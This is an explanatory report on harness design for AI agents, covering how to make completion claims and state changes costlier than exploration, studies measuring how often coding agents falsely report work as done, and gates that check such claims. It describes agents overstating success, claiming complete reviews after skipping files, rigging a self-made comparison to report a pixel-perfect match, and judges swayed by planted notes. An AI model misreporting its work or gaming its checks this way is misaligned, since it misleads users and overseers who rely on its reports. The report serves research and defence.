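# Making Commitment and Completion Costlier than Exploration in AI Agent Workflows

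## What does it mean to make finishing harder than exploring?

In AI agent design, asymmetric friction means making some of an agent's steps harder than others. Reading, searching and trying things out stay easy, while changing something that other people rely on or declaring the work finished requires extra evidence, waiting, attention or permission. Similarly, a bank clerk can look up a balance alone but needs a second signature for a large transfer.

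### How an agent runs

An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools. The model only produces text, so a tool call is text in an agreed format that names a program and its inputs, such as a request to read a file, run a query or send a message. Other software, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes the harness as the scaffolding around a model. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, sets four conditions: a loop of reasoning, acting and observing; a set of tools; some management of what the model sees; and at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys it. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes deciding when a run may stop among the harness's jobs, and much of what follows depends on that job.

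Anthropic's developer documentation for the coding agent Claude Code illustrates the loop with a request to fix the failing tests in one file. The model first calls a tool to run the tests, and the harness returns three failures. It then calls a tool to read two files. Next it edits one of them and runs the tests again, and all three pass. On the fourth turn it replies that the bug is fixed and the tests pass. The run ends there because a reply without a tool call ends a run. The reply is true in this case, but the basic loop would have ended the same way if the model had written it right after reading the files, before changing any code.

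Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, works in much the same way. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes the harness as purely mechanical and says the model decides when to stop. The harness emits one signal whenever the loop ends and another, optional one when the model declares the task complete. In the unattended "autopilot" mode, a model that stops without declaring completion gets a reminder, and the loop starts again. The reminder tells the model not to declare completion while errors or remaining steps are outstanding, but no separate call checks for them. An agent that is permanently stuck may therefore be inclined to declare completion, because only that gets it out of the loop.

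Declaring a task done takes an agent no effort unless someone sets requirements for doing so. De Macedo complains that an agent that hits an obstacle can report a success that never happened, and that politely instructing it not to is the weakest control. How often this happens has to be measured.

### Four kinds of step

Suppose a company discovers that its billing software charges some customers twice when they change plans. It asks an agent to fix the bug, migrate the live customer table (restructure the database records the software uses every day) and email the affected customers. The agent's steps fall into four kinds.

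An exploratory action is reading, searching or testing that has no lasting effect outside a disposable workspace. A workspace change is an edit inside that workspace, such as to a private copy of the code or data. A state-changing action alters something that other people or systems rely on. A completion claim is the agent's statement that the task is done.

| Step | Kind | If it turns out wrong |
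|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the bug report and search the billing code | Exploratory action | Search again |
| 2. Query the live customer table to count the double charges | Exploratory action | Query again |
| 3. Run the existing tests in an isolated environment | Exploratory action | Run them again |
| 4. Edit the billing code on a private branch and add a test for the bug | Workspace change | Discard the branch |
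| 5. Rehearse the migration on a copy of the customer table | Workspace change | Delete the copy |
| 6. Draft the email | Workspace change | Rewrite it |
| 7. Merge the fix and put it into service | State-changing action | Put the old version back and refund anyone charged wrongly in between |
| 8. Migrate the live customer table, deleting the old columns | State-changing action | Restore a backup, if a good one exists |
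| 9. Email the affected customers | State-changing action | Send a correction |
| 10. Report that the task is finished | Completion claim | Reopen the task, if somebody notices |

Researchers classify agent actions in slightly different ways. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what the agent knows from what it has changed in the world. The harness can always roll back the first by cutting text from the model's context, but it can roll back the second only in part. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) label every tool as pure, read, write or destructive, and they decide whether a tool is destructive by its consequences. Sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox, but they count it as destructive because the recipients have read it. In this report's terms, step 9 is an irreversible action, meaning that nobody can reasonably undo it. The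 correction that follows is compensation, a later action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses a finer scale of twelve classes, which run from reading records through moving funds to creating further agents.

Workspace changes need their own category because a coding agent does most of its writing in the workspace. A plain division into reads and writes would group step 4 with step 8, even though deleting a branch undoes step 4 and may not undo step 8. Agents also need a place to try things that may fail. *Planarian* (2026) points out that they often solve hard tasks by search, either attempting a task several times or following one plan, backing out and following another. That only works if the leftovers of the abandoned plan do not affect the next one.

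However, exploration can also cause harm. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates an outage by reading logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarising them and preparing a message to the team's chat channel. Each step looks reasonable alone, but together they can leak the key. Steps 2 and 9 of the billing task could leak customers' records in the same way. Reading can also block a change that the agent needs to make later, as it does in some of the 60 small artificial worlds that *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) uses to test agents. Giving agents easy read access is a sensible default, except where the data is secret or reading it triggers a rule.

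### Friction and its five forms

Friction is anything that makes a step harder to take. It often arises by accident, through bad forms and slow offices, but designers also add it on purpose. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) defines deliberate friction as constraints that slow, interrupt or redirect an otherwise effortless workflow. For agents, it helps to distinguish five forms of friction.

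Time is the work a step requires. Applying for a job used to be tedious, so most people applied for few, as the essayist Zvi Mowshowitz notes in a 2025 piece on levels of friction. Evidence is proof that must be provided before the step goes through, such as the receipt a shop requires before it gives a refund. Attention means that a person has to look. GitHub's *Deleting a repository* tells owners to read the warnings and then type the name of the code repository they are about to delete. Delay postpones the effect without giving anyone more to do. Gmail can hold a sent message for 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, according to Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*. After that, the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send* warns, the message can't be recalled. Authority restricts who may take the step. GitHub's version for companies' own servers allows an organisation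 to let only its owners delete repositories.

These forms of difficulty don't constrain an agent the way they constrain a person. Paperwork that takes a clerk twenty minutes takes an agent seconds, and Mowshowitz reports that AI-written applications have already swamped public portals for software jobs. An agent can type a repository's name as easily as it can request the deletion, so a typed confirmation adds no protection unless a person has to type it. Requirements for evidence, delay or authority work better, provided that the harness enforces them and the agent cannot fabricate the evidence.

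Programmers already work with asymmetric friction, though they mostly don't call it that. In Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, a programmer edits files, commits them (saves a snapshot on their own machine) and later pushes the commits to a server shared with colleagues. *Rewriting History*, a chapter of the *Pro Git* manual, leaves programmers largely free to reorder, merge or delete commits before the push, but advises them to treat pushed work as final unless they have good reason to change it. Rewriting a pushed commit leaves colleagues with a different version of the same change. The push command is no longer than the commit command, so the extra friction comes from convention and from the reviews that many teams require before shared code changes. Terraform, a tool for managing cloud infrastructure, builds the friction into the software. Operators can run its "plan"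 command as often as they like to see what would change, but its "apply" command, by default, makes the changes only after they type "yes".

### Why the two costly steps belong together

Writing to a database and saying "finished" belong together because after either one, other people stop checking and start relying on the result. Once the agent has migrated the customer table, the billing software reads the new records. Once it has reported success, an engineer closes the ticket, the support desk tells callers the problem is over, and the finance department sends the month's invoices. None of them repeats the agent's tests, because the report was meant to spare them that work.

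Two of the technical proposals group the final answer with actions that change something outside the agent. Chen, Dong and colleagues list the final output to the user among an agent's external effects, along with messages and network requests. They say an effect commits when it becomes durable or visible outside and the harness can no longer roll it back automatically. In *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) count submitting a final result as a state-changing action, because deleting a mistake from the agent's own history doesn't restore a changed record or withdraw a submitted answer.

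The two steps fail differently, though. If the agent wrongly says that the bug is fixed, the company can reopen the task, and the harm depends on how long the mistake goes unnoticed. An hour's delay does little harm, but if a billing cycle passes, customers are double-charged again. If the agent deletes the wrong columns from the live table, the damage is immediate, and without a backup it can't be undone. A completion claim can therefore be checked after the agent makes it, as long as nobody acts on it before this check, which is called a completion gate, but a deletion has to be checked before it happens.

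Hard-to-reverse actions and completion claims also pass through different parts of the harness. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* recommends giving hard-to-reverse actions dedicated tools, so that the harness can recognise each one and ask the user to confirm it. In the basic loop, a completion claim is a reply with no tool call, so controls that monitor tool calls don't detect it. A company could guard every write to its database and still accept every completion claim unchecked. To check these claims, the developer has to add a control at the end of the run. Anthropic's Claude Code provides a hook for this, a point at which the developer's own code runs when the agent finishes.

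### The case for asymmetry, and the worry

An error does the least harm before anyone depends on the result. If the migration script mangles accented names, the agent can find out at step 5, when it only has to delete a copy, or at step 8, when the error has damaged the company's customer records. Making step 5 harder makes the second outcome more likely, because an agent that meets an obstacle every time it checks something will check less and guess more. Adding obstacles at every step also spreads reviewers' attention thin. Wang and colleagues put a typical customer-service task at 30 to 80 messages between agent, user and tools, and few people would review 80 messages carefully. In the billing task, making finishing harder than exploring means the agent stops four times instead of ten.

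Wang and colleagues also have some direct evidence on which steps to review. In their system, a small model does the work and runs read-only calls freely, but the harness holds its first state-changing action until a much larger model has reviewed the steps leading up to it. On a benchmark of airline customer service, the small model alone succeeded in 80% of attempts and the large model alone in 86%. The combination also reached 86%, with about 3 calls to the large model per task instead of 14. On a retail version of the benchmark, they then tested variants with more review. In one, the large model also checked replies to the customer, and in another it checked every batch of steps, including reads. Calls to the large model more than tripled, tasks took at least two and a half times as long, and the success rate fell. The success rate may have fallen because each extra review is another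 chance to reject a sound step.

The result supports putting review at the boundary, but review there did not make up for a weak worker. On a benchmark of long business workflows, the small model scored 7%, the large model 15%, and the two combined under 11%. The reviewer in these experiments was also a model, so the result may not carry over to human reviewers, whose attention can lapse.

The main worry about asymmetric friction is that people and agents will avoid the harder step or find a way around it. Mowshowitz observes that even easily surmountable barriers make people do far less of something. He thinks friction is bad by default, though sometimes a system depends on it. If a live migration needs a database administrator's signature and a day's wait, an engineer may settle for a clumsier fix that leaves the old table alone, or find an unguarded way to change the table. If finishing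 requires a passing test, an agent can write a test that cannot fail. Chen and Gero had a mild version of this problem with one of their experimental chatbots, which refused prompts shorter than 20 words. The rule was so easy to get around that they had to add a filter against repeated sentences.

The other danger is rubber-stamping, which means approving a step without an examination that could have led to refusal. An approval prompt asks a person to allow or refuse one pending action. Anthropic's permission table shows that Claude Code, in its manual mode, reads files without asking but asks before running shell commands or editing files, so even a workspace change like step 4 can trigger a prompt. In Anthropic's example, Claude Code asks to run a test suite, and one of the possible answers is to stop asking about that command. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*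 (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes how too many prompts lead users to click "approve" by reflex, while too few let irreversible damage through. Prompts that people rubber-stamp still interrupt them.

Adding more friction does not solve that problem. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites earlier work on deliberate slowdowns in which the benefit rose and then fell as friction increased. With too little friction, users skimmed, and with too much, they were burdened for no benefit. Chen and Gero's own experiment suggests that the kind of effort matters as well as the amount. They gave 24 people short writing tasks with six deliberately awkward chatbots, all of which increased the workload and the time taken. The added effort helped when people put it into the task itself and got in the way when they spent it on satisfying the constraint. The study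 was small and did not involve approving an agent's actions, so it offers only a hint about approval prompts. For step 8, it might suggest showing the database administrator how many customer records the migration will alter and asking whether that number is right, since anyone can type "confirm" without knowing.

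## How often do agents report work as finished when it is not?

In real coding sessions, more than a third of agents' reports contain at least one claim that is false or that the agent's own records don't support, as Yang, He and colleagues found in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026). Other studies give rates from 3% to more than 80%, largely because they count different things and divide by different totals.

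### Reports from real sessions

Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of 435 coding-agent reports (37.24%), and 100 of those 162 contained two or more. The reports came from SWE-chat, a collection of logged conversations between developers and coding agents in public code repositories. The researchers drew 500 sessions at random, took one report from each where they could, and kept the 435 that clearly described work the agent had done. One author compared the claims in each report with the conversation and tool records before it, and another verified the results. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it clearly went beyond what the records established, but the absence of a test was not enough.

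This share includes reports with errors such as a wrong file count, even if the work is complete, so it isn't quite the rate of false completion claims. But some claims could not be confirmed or refuted from the logs, and reports containing them stayed in the total, so the true share may be higher. The logs came from developers who chose to publish them, and the collection leaves out companies' private code.

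To learn what unfaithful claims are about, Yang and colleagues took a second set of cases from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In 20,574 sessions, Tang, Chen and colleagues had found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to the agent, and they classed 22.58% of these as inaccurate self-reporting. From that category, Yang and colleagues kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. They could classify 339 claims, some under more than one heading.

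| Type of claim | Share of the 339 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent raises a search limit from 100 to 20,000 and promises "all" findings, but the page still requests 100 |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reports 14 pending to-do files when there are 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent blames one audio component for a silence without isolating it |
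| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reports a new fix as live and healthy, but the health check covered the previous version |

The random sample estimates how common unfaithful claims are. The disputed claims show which kinds users notice and agents concede, but they exclude false claims that nobody caught. Multiplying 37.24% by 69.3% therefore would not give the rate of false success.

Resolving a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three turns and 5.57 minutes, so a few long disputes pull the averages up. The minutes exclude the time between the agent's reply and the user's next message, when the user was presumably reading or checking. The figures also exclude claims that users believed, which may well do more harm.

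Inaccurate self-reporting by agents doesn't seem to be declining as fast as other problems. Tang and colleagues found that developers clashed with agents less often over the period they studied, which ended in April 2026, but that inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of those clashes.

### Failures reported as successes

False claims are easier to count on a benchmark, where a program can check the result without the agent seeing the outcome. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared 66 configurations of model, harness and benchmark, then read all the failures of the model Kimi K3 in the openJiuwen harness on 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. The agent failed 45 of the tasks. It wrote a final report in 35 of those failures, and each time it claimed to have verified all the requirements. Since it passed only 18 tasks, at least 66% of its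 reports of full verification must have been false.

That result comes from one pairing, with one counted run per task, and other agents do better. In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes programs to control a simulated two-armed robot. It ends an attempt by calling a "done" function, in which it states whether it succeeded. A hidden verifier then checks the physical outcome. In the benchmark's terms, an overclaim is a claim of success after a failure, and an underclaim is a claim of failure after a success. The last row of the table is calculated from the published counts.

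| 75 attempts each | GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI | Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's harness | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 20 | 38 | 41 |
| Overclaims, as a share of failures | 3 (15.0%) | 13 (34.2%) | 11 (26.8%) |
| Failures with no claim | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| Underclaims, as a share of successes | 1 (1.8%) | 0 | 1 (2.9%) |
| Share of success claims that were false | 5% | 27% | 27% |

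Twenty-seven of the errors were overclaims and two were underclaims. When Claude Opus 5 failed a task and made a claim about the result, it wrongly reported success about half the time in both Claude Code and the benchmark's own harness. It appears more honest in Claude Code only because more of its attempts there hit a limit before it could claim anything.

The last row matters most to someone who receives a report of success. Its figures depend on both how often the agent fails and how it reports failure, so an agent that rarely fails can have a low rate of false reports even if it seldom admits failure.

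Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, in which agents from eight model families serve simulated customers and a program checks the resulting database. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 616 ended with a message that claimed success, such as an assurance that a refund had gone through. That is 36% of failures but only 6% of all runs, so the rate depends heavily on which total is used. Advani classified the messages by matching phrases, and human labels agreed with 91.5% of the classifications in a sample of 200.

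False success made up 45% to 48% of failures in airline and retail service but only 3% in telecom support, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Agents may make fewer false claims when someone else can see the outcome, but the evidence comes from a single domain with 15 false successes, and Advani treats the idea as a hypothesis.

On a second benchmark, a set of everyday app tasks called AppWorld, Advani found that agents reported success in 75.8% of failures overall. This figure needs more caution because it comes from older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and excludes runs that ended without a status and agent designs that always reported success.

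### Reviews that skip files

Agents make false claims about their effort as well as their results. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files for tasks such as security audits and mathematical proof checks. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, uses each agent's tool records to determine which files it opened. The standard is lenient, since a file counts as covered if the agent received even one line unique to it.

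Even so, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the missed files. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading, and together they account for 80.4% of the incomplete runs. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Smyth and colleagues designed the five review tasks to be demanding, and they warn against applying the rates to agent work in general.

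AI companies also measure this behaviour and publish some of the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In one test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a model must summarise a coding session in which tests fail and features are missing. According to Digital Applied (2026), the older Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8.

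That is a large improvement, but Fable 5 did much worse on OverclaimBench, where it falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of its 53 incomplete runs. This may be because a failing test appears in the session for the model to report, whereas nothing in a file review flags a file that the agent never opened. If so, a low score on Anthropic's test is weak evidence about omissions.

The same system card describes failures during ordinary work inside the company. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises the card's account of 886 internal sessions, which includes skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and guesses presented as facts. These are recurring patterns and don't establish a rate. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports that, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour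 as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That category is much broader than false completion claims, so the figure can't be compared with the others.

### Two reports that turned out to be wrong

In one case that Yang and colleagues describe, a user reported that a program was failing because database tables were missing. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables at startup, and told the user that the tables would now exist before anything queried them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent looked inside the routine only after the user complained. The routine split the SQL commands for creating the tables into chunks and threw away any chunk that began with a comment. Every chunk did, so the routine ran without creating any tables.

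The other case concerns a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into a shared project. A contributor had made the changes in a fork, a separate copy of the project, and the pull request tracked a branch there. The agent merged the code, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done." But it had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, so the pull request had not changed. The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried another branch name, which didn't help, then found the mistake and pushed to the fork. This time it checked that the pull request contained the new work and could be merged.

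In both cases the agent did real work, and a reviewer looking for signs of effort would have found them. Running the tests again would not have exposed the second error, because the code was fine but had gone to the wrong place.

### Why agents make false completion claims

Agents often do part of a job and report as if they had done all of it. In 110 of the 339 disputed claims, the agent said the work was complete when it wasn't, as in the pull request, and in 71 it said the code would work under conditions that the code didn't handle. The records show that the work fell short of the claims, but not why the agents left this out of their reports. In OverclaimBench, the skipped files all fitted within each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so a lack of room doesn't explain why the agents skipped them. The more capable Claude and GPT models did not disclose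 their gaps more often than the weaker ones in the same family.

Agents also mistake a successful call for the result it was meant to produce. The database repair is an example, and 56 of the disputed claims are of this kind. In another case, an agent tested a rebuilt plugin with a mock client instead of the real application. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would start without hanging, but it hung the next time the user tried it.

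Agents also often produce the evidence for their own claims that work is finished. None of the harnesses that Li and colleagues tested shows the agent the grading criterion, so the agent has to devise its own check. In one task, Kimi K3 had to design a small game console whose video output matched a reference image exactly. It built its own model of the console to compare against, and its repairs removed most of the mismatch. It then made the remaining mismatch disappear from the comparison by checking frame 40 of the design's output against frame 60 of its model. It reported a pixel-perfect match, but the grader found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong. In a different harness, Kimi K3 fixed the remaining defect and passed.

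Telling the agent to recheck its work did not help. The openJiuwen harness reminds the agent to check every requirement again before it finishes. This reminder appeared in 54 of the 63 tasks, but it did not decide the outcome in any of the paired runs that Li and colleagues read closely. On the console task, the agent spent seven more turns repeating the same faulty comparison. In three other failures, it noticed a discrepancy but blamed something outside its own work, and the grader then failed it on that discrepancy. These traces are good evidence of how particular runs went wrong, but Li and colleagues did not repeat the tasks with the grader's criterion supplied, so nobody knows how many of the 35 false reports that would have prevented.

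The role of training is mostly conjecture. Models learn partly from rewards for finished tasks, and Smyth and colleagues suggest that a model may earn the same reward for claiming to have done the work as for doing it. A grader might prefer a confident report to one that admits a gap. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always did what it reported and never had to learn the difference.

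There is some evidence that training can miss false reports. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two training runs in which an agent tried to deliver audio clips before it had permission, and the tool rejected the attempt. One agent admitted the error, and the other claimed to have delivered the clips. Both later got permission, delivered the clips and received full reward, because the automatic verifier looked only at the final state. The equal rewards neither favoured nor discouraged the false report. A language model used as the grader might actively favour false reports, because it could reward confident endings. Advani asked five models to judge whether runs had succeeded, and reported the effect of closing language for three of them. Confident closing language swayed all three, whatever the actual outcome.

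None of this proves that training causes false claims in the agents people use. Some agents may instead misjudge their progress. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), which tests agents in simulated physical environments, found that some agents reported success after making no progress. They may have misread the situation or used the report as a default way to stop, but the test could not distinguish between these explanations.

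Smyth and colleagues also suggest that the incentive to make false claims grows as tasks get harder, because the work takes more effort while the claim still takes little. Advani's AppWorld results suggest the opposite, with false success making up 88% of failures on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest.

OpenAI has tried to train this behaviour out of its models. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI traced false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of the OverclaimBench runs that they left incomplete. Perhaps the training on impossible tasks did not generalise to tasks that are possible but tedious.

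## How can a workflow check a completion claim before accepting it?

A completion gate checks the agent's claim against a stated condition, then accepts the claim, sends the agent back to work, or ends the run as unfinished. Gates differ mainly in who decides and on what evidence.

Suppose the agent in the billing task runs its migration script with a leftover setting, so the script changes the rehearsal copy a second time and never touches the live customer table. The agent then reports that it has migrated the live table. The comparison table lists six kinds of gate, roughly from weakest to strongest, and how each would probably handle that report.

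| Gate | What decides | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Bare "done" signal | The agent's word | Accepts the report |
| Second confirmation | The agent's word, given twice | Accepts the report |
| Self-review | The agent, after rereading its work | Accepts the report, since the script itself is correct |
| Separate evaluating model | Another model, often reading only the agent's record | Rejects it only if the model notices which database the script used |
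| Executed tests | The result of a program | Accepts the report if the tests run on the copy |
| Independent check of the world's state | A query to the live table | Rejects the report, because the old columns are still there |

### Gates that rely on the agent's word

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) surveyed 17 widely used agent frameworks, chosen for coverage and not at random. Thirteen normally stop when the model signals that it has finished, for example with a fixed phrase, a call to a "finish" tool or a reply without a tool call. Three use their own records to decide when to stop, and the documentation for the last one didn't make clear which approach it uses.

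Even products built for long unattended jobs may work this way. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a goal command that keeps it working for hours, and according to OpenAI's *Follow a goal*, it stops when it is confident that it has reached the stopping condition. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek published a harness in August 2026, and *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) points out that its documentation calls completion "worker self-declaration". The harness checks that the declaration comes from a party entitled to make it, but that check doesn't establish whether the declaration is true.

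The next step up is for the harness to send one message asking again when the agent tries to stop, then accept the next attempt. This might catch a forgotten step, but it doesn't help when the agent has misjudged its progress. Wang, Wang and Wu collected replies in which models had called a half-finished task complete, then asked the models what stage the task had reached. All 820 answers were "completed" again. Deleting the earlier wrong answer from the conversation corrected at most 0.6% of any model's answers.

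A workflow can have the agent review its own work before it confirms that a task is complete. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) uses two messages to prompt this review. One tells the agent to reread every change and look for mistakes. The other tells it to run what it changed and read the actual output, and warns that rereading the code is not evidence. *Goal Mode in Codex CLI* (2026) describes a similar audit in Codex's goal command. Before marking a goal complete, the agent must turn the objective into concrete deliverables and list the evidence for each requirement. Passing tests are not enough if they don't cover the whole objective.

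These are better instructions than "are you sure?", but the agent still decides whether its work is complete. In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) tested several gates on 288 task records, each with a deliberate fault that should have kept the run going. A self-check by Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 252 of them, the same number as a rule that accepted any completion signal. Newer models may do better, but the reminders Li and colleagues studied with Kimi K3 didn't help much either.

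### A second model as judge

Anthropic reports in an engineering post about building whole applications with agents that agents tend to praise their own work even when a person would find it mediocre. Its solution was a harness with three agents. A planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator builds the application, and an evaluator clicks through the running result as a user would. Before each stretch of work, the generator and evaluator agree in writing on what "done" will mean. The agreement for a game's level editor had 27 criteria. If any of the evaluator's grades falls below a set threshold, the work goes back to the generator with the reasons.

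Anthropic compared this harness with a single agent by having each build a retro game maker once. The single agent's application looked right, but the characters didn't respond to the controls. The harness produced a playable game at more than 20 times the cost. The planner had also specified a much more ambitious product, so this single comparison doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed. A later run, for a music program, gives more direct evidence, because the evaluator found that users couldn't drag audio clips along the timeline and that the record button switched on without recording anything.

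In early runs, the evaluator found real problems but then reasoned that they were minor and approved the work. Anthropic made it stricter over several rounds of reading the evaluator's logs and rewriting its instructions. When a more capable model began doing the building work, the evaluator became an unnecessary expense on tasks that model could do reliably alone, but it remained useful on tasks at the edge of the model's ability.

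Claude Code's goal command applies the same idea with much less computation. The user types a condition, such as all tests in one folder passing. After each turn, a small, fast model reads the condition and the conversation and judges the condition not yet met, met or impossible. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* notes that this model runs no commands and opens no files, so the condition must be something that the agent's own output can demonstrate. Sean Brownell of the software company Sprinklr told VentureBeat that Anthropic and OpenAI had released the same command days apart but disagreed about who decides when a task is done.

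Letting the judge inspect the work directly should help, but the judge can still reach the wrong verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) gave four models tools to examine finished tasks, then added a one-sentence note falsely saying that an expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite conclusion. This overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In one case, a judge queried a database and confirmed that all 200 rows had migrated, but failed the run anyway because the supposed expert had failed it. When the two Claude judges went wrong, they had usually investigated and reached the right conclusion, then deferred to the note. On four of the five sets of tasks, judges were easier to persuade to fail good work than to pass bad work.

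An evaluator should therefore receive the task and the finished work, but no opinions of the work. Even the agent's own report should be withheld, since Advani found that confident closing messages sway model judges. *StateAct* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer, gives its evaluator the user's original instruction and access to the machine, but none of the agent's history, plans or reasons for finishing. The evaluator has to find the file or database that the instruction names, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent made. In the billing task, such an evaluator would have to find the live customer table itself.

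### Checks that don't depend on a model's opinion

A workflow can test a completion claim by running a program instead of relying on a model's judgement. *StateGate* (2026) keeps two records of progress, one where the agent writes its claims and one that only the harness can write to. Before the agent can leave the analysis stage, a gate counts the files the agent has saved to disk. If some are missing, the harness sends the agent back with a list of them, and it stops the run after a set number of retries. A check like this targets the skipped files that Smyth and colleagues found in agents' reviews.

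However, a test only covers the environment where it runs. The billing tests could all pass in the isolated environment while the live table stayed unchanged. Checking the state of the world means inspecting what the task was supposed to change. *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) accepts an agent's claim of progress on a desktop task only after a verifier has examined the relevant evidence. On a benchmark of such tasks, this harness raised one model's success rate from 31.6% to 62.2%, but a much stronger model improved only from 75.2% to 78.9%. The harness also changed how the agents planned and remembered their work, so the gains can't all be attributed to the verifier.

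### Evidence-Carrying Termination

Evidence-Carrying Termination (ECT), which Liu designed and tested, lets an agent finish only if a program can trace every required claim in its answer to recorded tool results. Suppose the billing task also asks how much the company overcharged customers from March to May, and the agent answers $18,400. ECT would handle that answer in five steps.

1. **Trusted requirements.** Before the run, someone other than the agent specifies what the answer must contain. Here it is one figure that covers the affected customers and those three months, and the agent may calculate it by adding monthly totals. The requirements also set how much evidence the figure needs and how much rounding is acceptable.
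2. **Ledger of receipts.** During the run, the harness records a receipt for each tool call. The receipt shows whether the call succeeded, where in the response the value appears, and which customers and dates it covers. It also holds hashes of the request and response, which are short fingerprints that change if the data changes.
3. **Certificate.** When the agent wants to stop, it submits a form with fingerprints of the task and the ledger. For each claim, the form gives the item, the value, the supporting receipts and the calculation, such as "March–May overcharge; $18,400; receipts 4, 7 and 9; sum".
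4. **Checks.** The verifier confirms that the certificate belongs to this task and this ledger, and that no required claim is missing. It then confirms that each cited receipt exists, records a successful call and covers the right customers and dates.
5. **Deterministic replay.** The verifier adds the three monthly totals itself and compares the result with $18,400.

Liu writes the decision as V(C, E, R), where C is the certificate, E the ledger of evidence and R the requirements. The value is "complete" only if every check passes. Otherwise it is "continue", and the agent receives codes identifying what failed. An error inside the verifier also gives "continue". The decision doesn't use a model, so the same three inputs always give the same result.

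Liu tested ECT in simulated tasks, starting some runs from a finished state and others with work still missing. Liu compared it with a controller, copied from existing agent software, that approved many completions by simple rules. In the 66 runs that started unfinished, the controller stopped too early in 40 and ECT in none. A model that read the full record stopped too early in 18 of those runs, and it failed to stop in 21 of the 66 runs that started finished.

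ECT reached a properly supported completion in 97 of 132 runs, compared with 92 for the controller. The controller's other 40 runs were all false completions, while ECT's other 35 ended without claiming completion. So ECT mostly turned false completions into visible failures and finished only a few more tasks. On average, each ECT run took 0.90 more turns and 4,653 more tokens (the chunks of text that models process), and cost about a quarter of a cent more. The extra 0.90 turns nearly doubled the length of the runs, which were very short.

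These results come from artificial tasks and a single model setup. Liu built the faults in the 288-record test around the rules that ECT enforces, which favoured ECT. The later runs added three new kinds of fault, and ECT still made no false completions in 18 runs, while the controller made 6.

The larger limitation is that the certificate shows only that an answer follows from the records. If the harness wrongly labels the rehearsal copy as the live customer table, the answer will be wrong even though every receipt is valid.

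### Completion contracts

A record of tool calls is especially weak evidence of completion when the task changes something, because a service can accept a request and never carry it out. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026) studied this problem on a live system that stores files at several independently run sites. Agents built on seven models had to copy a file to a named site and confirm that it had arrived, or delete a file from every site.

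An operator filled in a completion contract for each task before the agent started. For a copy, the contract required the target site to hold the right number of bytes within 30 seconds. A separate program checked the site every three seconds until the deadline, and the agent could neither change these checks nor see their results. The program returned "fulfilled", "violated" or, if it couldn't get enough readable evidence, "not determined".

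The researchers first ran 56 copying tasks without enforcing the contracts. The agents missed the deadline in 23 tasks but reported 21 of those as complete, and in 20 of the 21 they had read something back first. In six of those 20, the check showed that nothing had arrived, and the agent reported success anyway. In five, the agent treated a successfully submitted transfer job as proof of arrival, and in four it read the size of the whole folder instead of the file. In the other five, the file arrived too late.

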